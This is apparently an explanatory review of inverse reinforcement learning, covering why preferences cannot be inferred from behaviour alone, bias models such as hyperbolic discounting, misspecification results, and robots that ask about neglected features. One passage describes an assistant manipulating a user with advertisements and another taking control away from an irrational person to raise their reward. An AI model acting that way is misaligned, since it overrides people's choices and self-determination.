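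An assistant that cannot identify the reward function might still hope to find a safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the cost of getting it wrong by regret, which is the value of the best policy under the true reward function minus the value of the policy the assistant follows. They borrow a bound from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals. For any policy π that the assistant chooses,

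largest regret of π over all reward functions ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy over all reward functions

Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the assistant has to order either cake or salad. The worst possible regret is 2, when it orders the one worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it tosses a coin, its worst-case expected regret is 1, half the maximum, and no other policy can do better. But this worst case is taken over every reward function, including many implausible ones, so the practical question is whether the assistant has a principled way to rule those out.

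### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor, does not remove their impossibility result. This is surprising because similar results in machine learning usually disappear once a learner gives simpler hypotheses a higher prior. One natural reason nobody thinks the cake eater is a perfectly anti-rational salad lover is also that this explanation seems needlessly complicated.

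The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure simplicity. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. A million digits that repeat "01" have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because a program can do little better than list them. To apply Occam's razor to a person, the observer would choose the planner and reward function with the shortest joint program.

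Three kinds of pair, which they call degenerate, are always close to the shortest:

- a planner that acts out the person's policy by rote, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

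If the cake eater leaves an umbrella in the bakery, the first pair implies that they wanted nothing, the second that they wanted to lose the umbrella, and the third that losing it was the worst thing they could have done. None of the pairs allows for the possibility that they left it by mistake.

To see why they are simple, start with the shortest program for any compatible pair. Adding an instruction to apply p to R turns it into a program for the person's policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. To build the reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does, for example, the program runs the policy and checks whether the action matches. If these additions have a total length of at most c, then

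K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. The true pair, whatever it is, can therefore be shorter than a degenerate pair by at most c.

A similar argument shows that an assistant relying on simplicity would have almost no reason to infer a person's actual preferences rather than their exact opposite. The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. The pair (−p, −R) therefore produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel, and its program is longer by little more than those two signs.

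These proofs depend on the programming language. In an ordinary language the extra instructions are short. But someone could invent a language in which the character "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes millions of characters, and Occam's razor would then select the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions are short. How to define "reasonable" exactly is an open problem. The restriction seems mild, since anyone who designed a language to favour the correct pair would already need to know that pair.

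They also conjecture that a sensible account of a person, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational, is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is qualitative. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to specify the size of every such bias in every situation and settle questions on which people disagree. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people in another study changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule that extracts preferences from behaviour, and have not found one.

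The main result does not depend on the conjecture. Even if a sensible account were as simple as the degenerate ones, Occam's razor could not distinguish it from them. If the conjecture is true, the razor favours the wrong accounts. Under the usual prior, which halves an account's probability for each additional bit of program, an account that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less probable.

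Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the degenerate pairs, according to a proof that Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but admit hybrids, such as a person who acts by rote in half of all situations and gets exactly what they want in the other half.

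One objection is that a similar argument applies to physics, where nobody concludes that Occam's razor fails. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and a similar construction gives a degenerate split in which a "law" generates the whole history and ignores the initial conditions. The analogy is fair, but both splits of the universe predict the same events, so confusing them does no harm. An assistant separates the reward function from the planner and acts on the reward function, so a wrong split changes what it does. Simplicity may well be enough for predicting a person, and the theorems do not rule this out.

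### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an assistant needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The assistant cannot learn them from observation. Two examples are "People usually pick the better option" and "People do not want to lose their umbrellas".

The theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, yet people constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes, and often agree. They could not do this from behaviour and simplicity alone, so they must share further assumptions. The food truck observers, for example, seem to have all assumed that people plan near-rationally, which may be wrong about a particular person.

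IRL can be very useful with suitable assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. It is fairly safe to assume that drivers want to reach their destination without wasting much time or effort. An assistant that helps with a career decision or a difficult email has far fewer safe assumptions to start from. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data, and some researchers have tried to supply such assumptions by modelling particular biases.

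The process that produces behaviour could also provide evidence of preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but each fits her call when combined with a different way of judging Bob's hand. If an observer could see that Alice reasons from the cards and ignores Bob's manner, the money explanation would seem much more plausible.

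This requires the observer to know which parts of her reasoning represent the cards and which represent Bob, and nobody can yet read that from a human brain. Even knowing an agent's complete algorithm may not be enough to determine its preferences. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a different button. That is its entire program, yet several reward functions seem like natural descriptions of what it wants. For instance, the agent may want to press whichever button the switch selects, or it may want to press the first button and the switch may interfere with that.

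The switch resembles a problem for any assistant that can influence its user. If an assistant shows someone manipulative advertisements and they buy the product, the assistant may conclude that they like the product. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an action overrides a person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves that reward function badly. Applying this test requires knowing the correct reward function, so it does not solve the original problem. They also point out that even an assistant with the correct reward function could often increase the person's reward by taking control away from them if they are irrational. Their model has no term for the person's self-determination, which many people would want such an assistant to respect.

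### Inferring preferences and beliefs together

Alice's case also shows why beliefs make the problem harder. By Rawat and Rust's formula, in a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, an observer can learn 20 numbers from behaviour but needs 321 to describe the person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor. The observer has to assume the rest.

Economists usually assume rational expectations, that is, that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the real probabilities. Economists can then measure those probabilities and infer only the rewards. The assumption may be reasonable for a manager who has replaced bus engines for many years. But it rules out the false beliefs that an assistant most needs to notice, such as the sales manager's belief that a spreadsheet is final.

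Researchers can instead assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players whose researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. They could then infer each server's beliefs about how serve direction affects the chance of winning, although they had to restrict the form those beliefs could take. This approach suits tennis because everybody knows the aim, but in most joint work the assistant has to find out the aim too.

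Knowing an agent's aim does not always make the agent predictable. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this for AI systems, though their mathematics does not require the agent to be a machine. They assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and that in a familiar environment the agent correctly predicts the results of its actions and chooses the best action.

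Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that has learned how two treatments affect its patients. Doctors then consider using it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match all of the original data. In one, treatment A works for 80% of the new patients and treatment B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. An observer cannot tell which model the AI relies on, and so cannot predict which treatment the AI will choose.

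The data still narrow the possible values of the AI's estimate of A's advantage over B, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. In other cases the range lies entirely above or below zero, which rules out one of the choices. Data from more environments can narrow the range further. But if all parties know only that something has changed, and not how, past behaviour rules out nothing. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour cannot show whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. That belief concerns an event that never happens, so two agents can disagree about it and still always act alike.

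### What mistakes and more data can reveal

Under the right assumptions, a person's mistakes can reveal their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning what they like. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn their preferred action in each situation but, in general, nothing more. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can also estimate how much they prefer one option to another, because they choose a slightly worse option more often than a much worse one. The paper notes that, oddly, a person would have to know the exact value of every option to make mistakes in exactly the proportions this model predicts.

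When several reward functions fit the evidence, an assistant can plan for all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much performance an assistant may lose from this ambiguity, and propose choosing the policy with the best worst-case performance across those reward functions. This can work well for ambiguity like that in the bakery example, if the assistant has good grounds for considering only a few reward functions. It cannot replace normative assumptions, because if the planner is completely unknown, every reward function fits the evidence and the half-maximal regret bound applies to the cautious policy too.

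More demonstrations also help, within limits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a common form of IRL that assumes Boltzmann-like choices and a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their error measure largely discounts differences that barely affect behaviour. The guarantee holds even if the person does not choose as the model assumes, but the error is then measured from the best-fitting weights. If the person has a bias that the model leaves out, those weights may be some way from what the person wants, and more demonstrations will not correct this.

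## Diners who give in to temptation and learners that model their biases

Behaviour alone cannot show how a person plans, but researchers can model some of the ways people are known to plan badly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for temptation. In the main example, someone sets off for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. An observer who looks only at where the walk ends would conclude that this person likes doughnuts best, although the route suggests that they meant to have a meal.

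### Why the walker changes course

People often prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are far off, then switch once the smaller one is within reach. For example, someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on the thirtieth day take the $100 immediately instead of waiting for the $110. A common model of this pattern is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward the present value

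V = u / (1 + kD)

Here u is what the reward is worth on arrival, D is the delay, and k sets how steeply the person discounts.

Suppose k is 1, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal is worth 10. At the start of the walk, the doughnut is three steps away and the meal is five.

| Steps left to the doughnut shop | Value of the doughnut | Value of the meal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
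| 1 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 0 | 6.00 | 3.33 |

The walker sets off for the meal, is indifferent between the meal and the doughnut after one step, and at the shop door values the doughnut almost twice as much as the meal.

Exponential discounting, as in the bakery example, uses the same factor γ for every step of delay, so it cannot produce this reversal. The meal is always two steps further away than the doughnut, so the ratio of their values is always 10γ² to 6. The walker prefers the meal all the way to the cafe if γ is above about 0.77, and prefers the doughnut from the start if it is lower.

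Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. Naive planners expect to rank their options later as they do now. At the start of the walk, a naive planner who imagines standing at the shop door still compares 1.50 with 1.67 and expects to walk past. Sophisticated planners know their ranking will change, so they compare 6 with 3.33 and expect to go in.

A sophisticated planner can therefore avoid the shop if the meal is valuable enough. If the meal is worth 10, a detour of even one step lowers its value to 1.43, below the doughnut's 1.50, so the planner heads for the doughnut. If the meal is worth 13, its value by a route that is two steps longer and avoids the shop is 13/8, or 1.63, so the planner takes that route. The direct route would still end in the shop, because the meal's value there would be only 4.33, less than the doughnut's.

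### What an observer can infer from the walk

A learner is a program that infers a reward function from behaviour. If it assumes that people's preferences stay the same over time, it has to treat the choice at the shop door as one the walker would also have made at the start, so it concludes that the walker prefers doughnuts. An assistant that used this learner to order lunch would order doughnuts.

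Evans and colleagues' map also has a second doughnut shop, closer to the starting point. The walk therefore fails to reach the cafe and is also an inefficient way to get a doughnut, so a learner that assumes the walker is consistent has to attribute part of the route to random error. Predicting behavior accurately would not correct this mistake. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and a model could predict each cigarette and still be wrong about what this person values.

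Their own method considers many possible walkers. Each has particular tastes, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a discount rate k and a level of random error, and is either consistent, naive or sophisticated. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over all the combinations.

If the walker is naive and makes no random errors, the walk sets a lower and an upper bound on the value of the meal. In the example with k = 1, the meal must be worth more than 9, because the walker set off for it, and less than 18, because they gave in to the doughnut. Other discount rates give other ranges.

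| Discount rate k | Values of the meal that explain the walk, if the doughnut is worth 6 |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 8.4 to 12 |
| 1 | 9 to 18 |
| 2 | 9.4 to 30 |

One walk is not enough to determine k. But for every k above zero, the walker values the meal more than the doughnut, which is the opposite of what the consistent learner infers.

In a longer example, the same person takes three walks. Two end at a doughnut shop, and the third reaches the cafe by the long route that avoids temptation. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the third walk as an error.

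Since the walkers are imaginary, Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with those of human judges. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. But they were not just counting visits, or most would have chosen doughnuts.

In two other experiments, people explained single walks. In one, 120 participants knew that the walker was familiar with the area and had seen the walker go to the cafe twice before. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation highest or, for the long route, explanations about avoiding it. In the other, 71 participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested a false belief, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop was open, or a simple preference for one doughnut shop over the other.

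The model's three most likely explanations for each walk were the same as the participants'. It also rated false beliefs and simple preferences as more likely than temptation, because temptation explains the walk only if the person's tastes fall within a fairly narrow range. This suggests that an assistant needs information about a person's usual choices before it can recognise a lapse.

### Learning the bias from examples

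Evans and colleagues had to specify hyperbolic discounting in advance. If the person has a different bias, an explanation based on discounting can be badly wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late because they underestimated the work. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant using it might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

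Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. If the rewards are known, they can adjust the network until its policies match the person's. If the planner is known, they can keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result means they cannot learn both without further assumptions.

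They tried two sets of assumptions. Both include the assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks.

- **Known rewards.** The researchers know what the person wants in some tasks. The network learns how the person plans in those tasks, and the researchers then use it to infer the person's rewards in the others.
- **Near-optimal planning.** The person plans almost perfectly. The network first learns from simulated perfect planners, and the researchers then adjust the network and the rewards together to fit the person.

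They tested both methods on 12 simulated people moving around grids where seven squares carried a reward or penalty. One person planned perfectly, and two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. A short-sighted planner could see only nearby rewards, an overconfident one underestimated the chance of slipping off course, and an underconfident one overestimated it. The other six planned in the same ways but also made random errors.

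Shah and colleagues scored each method by giving its inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the planner obtained. The table gives average scores.

| How the learner models the person | People without random errors | People with random errors | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate perfect planners | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to imitate Boltzmann-rational planners | 75% | 85% | 80% |
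| Network that learns the bias, known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that learns the bias, near-optimal planning | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the bias gave better results overall than either fixed assumption, but much of the gain came from handling random errors. For people who made no random errors, it did no better than assuming perfect planning. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is, which is enough for a good score. The gains were largest for hyperbolic discounters who also made random errors. The known-rewards method scored over 98% for both kinds of discounter, compared with 77% and 75% for a network that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

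The last row shows that using a network lowers the score. An exact calculation scored higher than the learned planners for each of the five biased people who made no random errors, even though it wrongly assumed perfect planning. Shah and colleagues conclude that the practical approach is somewhere between learning everything from data and assuming one known bias.

The method that assumed near-optimal planning depended on that assumption. When the researchers skipped the training on perfect planners, its score fell from 86% to 3%. Without that training, the network could model the person as seeking out what they dislike, just as a diner who chooses cake could be modeled as an anti-rational salad lover.

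Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples with known rewards. This avoids much of the difficulty because the planner doesn't have to be modelled. The network came close to the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' test. The method can also learn from a gesture, such as pointing, that indicates a goal without achieving it. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data it makes the best possible use of the evidence, provided that new people behave like those in the training examples.

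Such examples are hard to obtain. *Human irrationality* points out that to pair real people's behaviour with their true rewards, researchers must first find out what those rewards are. If they rely on what people do or say, they need assumptions about the biases that affect both. Researchers can avoid this by assigning the goal, for instance by paying people for points in a game. But as Shah and colleagues note, people probably have different biases in different tasks, so a bias learned in a game may not apply to someone choosing lunch or planning a paper.

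### What a known bias can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* that a learner with the right model of a person's bias can infer more about what that person wants from biased behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour.

In the cafe walk, for example, if a perfect planner who does not discount walks straight to the cafe, the observer learns only that the meal is worth more than the doughnut. If a naive planner with a known k of 1 goes into the doughnut shop, the observer learns that the meal is worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the doughnut, so the lapse shows how strong the preference is as well as its direction.

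Chan and colleagues tested the idea in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which one they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Their behaviour gave about half the information needed to identify the reward function.

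A second set of simulations, with 64 possible reward functions, tested eight kinds of irrationality at different strengths. Every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses made the simulated person more informative than a rational one at at least one strength. The researchers suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot.

The benefit disappears when the model of the person is wrong. In the same simulations, a learner that treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational often ended up with a worse estimate of their rewards than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they have not noticed a larger one further away. The learner assumes they noticed both, and infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

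This result is harsher than that of Shah and colleagues, whose Boltzmann-rational learner still obtained 80% of the maximum reward. But Shah and colleagues' score depends on whether a planner can find valuable squares, while Chan and colleagues' measure heavily penalises a learner for being confident in the wrong reward function. The harsher measure is more relevant to an assistant that asks for confirmation when it is unsure, because such an assistant needs accurate confidence.

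The learner's model of a person's bias does not have to be exact. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true when the learner modelled short-sightedness as steep discounting but the person actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. In the cafe example, an observer who knows that the walker is a naive hyperbolic discounter can likewise infer that they prefer the meal without knowing k.

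For some purposes, though, even an exact model is not enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider someone with k = 1 who is deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1 point, exercising costs 16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. Before joining, the plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

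This is better than the 0 points for going home, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

To help, an assistant has to decide whether the person would be better off exercising. Evans and colleagues would use the undiscounted values, by which exercising is clearly better. The person at the gym door disagrees, and their behaviour does not show which view should count. Choosing the undiscounted values is therefore a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

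Any form of discounting other than exponential can produce such reversals. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the behaviour of a person who discounts in one of these ways does not reveal enough about the rewards to identify the optimal policy, even if the learner knows exactly how the person discounts. Their proof allows any reward function, whereas the learners in Chan and colleagues' more encouraging results had to choose between at most 64. A learner with good reason to consider only a few reward functions is in a much better position.

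### Which errors each model tolerates

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to work this out. A person with true reward function R* follows the policy g(R*), where g is the way they really plan. The learner assumes a different planner, f. With unlimited data, it settles on a reward function R_h that would produce the same behaviour under its own assumption:

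f(R_h) = g(R*)

The assumed planner is robust to the error if R_h is always close enough to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of closeness. The weaker standard requires R_h and R* to have the same best policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when an assistant cannot carry out the best policy and must choose among the rest.

| Assumed planner | Errors tolerated if the best policies must match | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
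|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The middle row helps explain why Boltzmann rationality works as well as it does. Under the weaker standard, a person's errors can follow almost any pattern, as long as in every situation they take the best actions most often and every other action occasionally. The walker who usually goes into the doughnut shop does not meet this condition, because going in is not the best action at the shop door by the undiscounted values.

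None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about what the person expects their actions to do. The second error matters for hidden priors. If the manager thinks a button opens the short template but it actually opens the long one, a learner that assumes the manager knows what the button does is making this error.

### How small errors become large

In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to nearly correct rewards. They tested this mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 means the rankings are roughly unrelated. They proved that any error in the discount factor, however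 small, can produce a distance of about 0.5.

The reason is potential shaping, which moves value between the steps of a plan. The person in the earlier example can eat a salad at home, worth 5, or walk to a bakery for cake. If their true discount factor is 0.90 but the learner assumes 0.91, both reward functions below fit their behaviour equally well under the learner's assumption.

| Reward for the walk | Reward for the cake | Value of the trip at 0.91 (assumed) | Value of the trip at 0.90 (true) |
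|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 10 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| −902 | 1,000 | 8.0 | −2.0 |

If the learner chooses the first, the error hardly matters. If it chooses the second, an assistant that plans with the true discount factor will conclude that the person should stay at home with the salad, even though they walked to the bakery. The error in the trip's value is the 0.01 error in the discount factor multiplied by the reward for the cake, so it can be arbitrarily large if the learner doesn't limit the size of rewards.

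A wrong assumption about the results of actions can do similar damage. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which someone who tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up-right, or diagonally down-right. Suppose one person gets 1 point for each of these moves, while another loses 1 point for going straight right and gets 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point for trying to move right, so a learner that watches them on this grid cannot tell them apart. On a grid that is not slippery, the first person gains a point by moving right and the second person loses one.

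Even a correct model can fail if the learner's estimate of the behaviour is slightly wrong, as it will be when the learner has seen only a limited number of choices. Someone with a very weak preference for cake behaves almost exactly like someone with a very weak preference for salad, but they rank the two options in opposite orders. Ignoring reward functions with very small values does not solve the problem, because potential shaping can add large numbers to both people's reward functions without changing what either person prefers.

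These are worst-case results, and some of the cases are far-fetched. Few people would find a walk to the bakery about 180 times as bad as eating a salad is good, and a learner that favours moderate rewards would choose the first row of the table. Skalse and Abate agree that ruling out implausible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true one is not ruled out too. The slippery grid is harder to dismiss because its rewards are all small. The learner makes a large mistake there, but people do sometimes have badly mistaken beliefs about what their actions will do.

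The learner can't rely on a poor fit to the data to reveal that its model is wrong, because the usual model can fit almost anything. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which estimates rewards using a form of the Boltzmann model, notes that some reward function fits any behaviour in which the person takes every action at least occasionally. One function that always fits sets each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. If the walker goes into the doughnut shop nine times out of ten, going in gets −0.1 and walking on gets −2.3. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate account in which people want whatever they do. The paper acknowledges that the recovered rewards may not be the person's own if the person does not choose as the model assumes.

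Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust explain that economists assume people choose perfectly, based partly on circumstances the observer cannot see. The one day in ten when the walker goes on to the cafe might then be a day when the doughnut shop has a queue. Both interpretations can predict the same choices, but an assistant that treats some choices as mistakes might help the person avoid them, while one that adopts the economists' interpretation would leave the person's choices alone.

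### Assuming less about the person

A learner can assume a limit on how much reward a person's errors lose them, without specifying how the person errs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies this to several people, none of whom has to plan perfectly. For each person, it finds all the reward functions under which their behaviour falls short of the best by no more than a stated amount.

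Suppose the doughnut is worth 6 points, and an observer knows that the walker's choice of lunch falls at most 5 points short of their best option. If the walker eats the doughnut, the meal can be worth at most 11. Suppose a second person with the same tastes goes to the cafe, and their choice falls at most 1 point short. The meal must then be worth at least 5. Together, the two choices put the meal's value between 5 and 11, so the observer still can't tell whether these people prefer the meal or the doughnut. If the first person's choice could fall at most half a point short, the range would shrink to between 5 and 6.5.

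With this method, the observer does not need to know whether the walker is naive, short-sighted or mistaken about the opening hours, but does need a limit for each person that comes from something other than that person's behaviour. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward function, while one loose enough to be safe may leave the assistant unable to tell which lunch to order.

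## Robots taught by people who leave things out

Someone who plans sensibly can still teach a robot the wrong reward function by leaving something out of a demonstration. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. The robot may conclude that the person does not care about the laptop, and later carry coffee uncomfortably close to it.

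### Asking about neglected features

Merker and colleagues treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's tilt and its distance from the laptop. The usual Boltzmann model has a single β for the whole demonstration. They give each feature its own:

P(demonstration) ∝ exp(sum over features of βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the feature's total over the demonstration, θᵢ is how much the person values it, and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects behaviour, so a person who does not care about the laptop (θ = 0) gives the same demonstrations as one who cares but is not paying attention to it (β = 0). The robot asks questions to try to tell these two cases apart.

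1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People tend to hold a feature steady when they attend to it, so a wide spread suggests neglect.
2. It compares each spread with those of simulated demonstrators who either attended to that feature or ignored it, and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features. If the scene contains many objects, a language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple.
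3. It names the neglected features and asks for more demonstrations that focus on them.
4. It fits one set of weights θ to all the demonstrations, but with different values of β. For the first demonstrations, β is low for the neglected features and high for the others. For the later ones it is the other way round, because someone who is concentrating on the laptop may pay less attention to the cup.

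This table uses invented counts to show why the last step matters. It assumes that each demonstration either satisfies a feature or does not. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula sets the feature's weight to the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures.

| | Successes in first 10 demonstrations | Successes in later 10 | Weight with β = 1 throughout | Weight with separate β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
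| Cup stays clear of the laptop | 5 | 9 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Cup stays upright | 9 | 6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

A robot that pools all 20 demonstrations underestimates both weights, because it treats lapses of attention as evidence of indifference. If β is set to 0 for whichever feature the person was neglecting, the robot learns each weight only from the demonstrations informative about it. If the person really were indifferent to the laptop, they would probably keep clear of it in only about half of the later demonstrations too, and its weight would stay near 0.

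Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm with four features: the distances to a laptop and a person, the height above the table, and the cup's tilt. Simulated demonstrators gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two features, then up to five more that addressed the robot's question. The robot generally recovered the reward faster than one that asked about random features, and did almost as well as one that knew which features were missing. The method helped less when the demonstrators had neglected height, because demonstrations that did well on the other three features often kept the cup low anyway.

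They then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm by guiding it with their hands. Each person taught it under three conditions, giving three demonstrations for each of two neglected features. The table gives the change in reward as a fraction of the range across all test movements.

| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Average change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
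|---|---|---|---|
| Only asked for a demonstration | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed how it would carry the mug | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature led to a significantly better reward function, but the differences in workload and preference could easily be due to chance. Some people who preferred to see the robot's movement liked having a concrete path to correct, although in that condition they often misidentified the robot's mistake.

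The gain in reward also depended on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. In the main comparison, the robot used separate values of β only when it had named a feature. Without separate values, the demonstrations in that condition made the reward worse by 0.017. When the researchers used separate values in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Merker and colleagues reply that unless a robot has asked a person to attend to a feature, it isn't entitled to assume that they did. On this view, much of the value of asking is that the robot then knows how to interpret the answer.

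The question was also ambiguous. When people heard that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance, while others moved the mug as far away as they could. The two kinds of demonstration shifted the inferred weight in opposite directions.

In the tests with people, the robot never had to distinguish neglect from indifference, which is the hardest part of the problem. The researchers always named the correct feature and told participants in advance that all four features mattered. The test for spread can also fail. If the laptop sits at the far edge of the table, the cup's distance from it may hardly change, and the robot could mistake this for careful attention. Finally, a filter based on what a typical person cares about could remove a feature that matters to someone unusual.

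*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on the same diagnosis, but the robot asks people for preferences instead of further demonstrations. The robot starts with a prior based on which features seem neglected, and tells the person which ones to consider when answering. In simulation and in a user study, this recovered the true reward faster than standard preference questions. If the diagnosis is wrong, the prior is too, and the method does not yet correct the error as answers arrive.

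### Household rules that nobody states

Merker and colleagues' robot must be given the possible features in advance. In a home, a person's unstated preference may be a rule about where things go or what to do first. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, built a benchmark called Preference-based Planning to test whether AI models can infer such rules. It contains 290 preferences. Of these, 75 concern how to carry out an action (such as how full to fill a cup), 135 concern choices such as where to store food, and 80 concern the order of tasks.

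In each test, the model receives three demonstrations from simulated homes without being told what they illustrate. It then gets an incomplete instruction, such as "Prepare an apple", in a new scene. The demonstrations show several habits at once, so the model must also work out which one is relevant. The main experiments cover choices such as storage, as well as the order of tasks.

Xu and colleagues compared plans that a model made directly from the demonstrations, after stating the rule it had inferred, and after receiving the correct rule from the researchers. They scored each plan by the number of actions they would have to insert, delete or replace to make it match a reference plan. Reference plans averaged about 16 actions for choices and 36 for order. Gemini 3.1 Pro saw video frames, while GPT-5.5 received exact written records of the scenes and actions.

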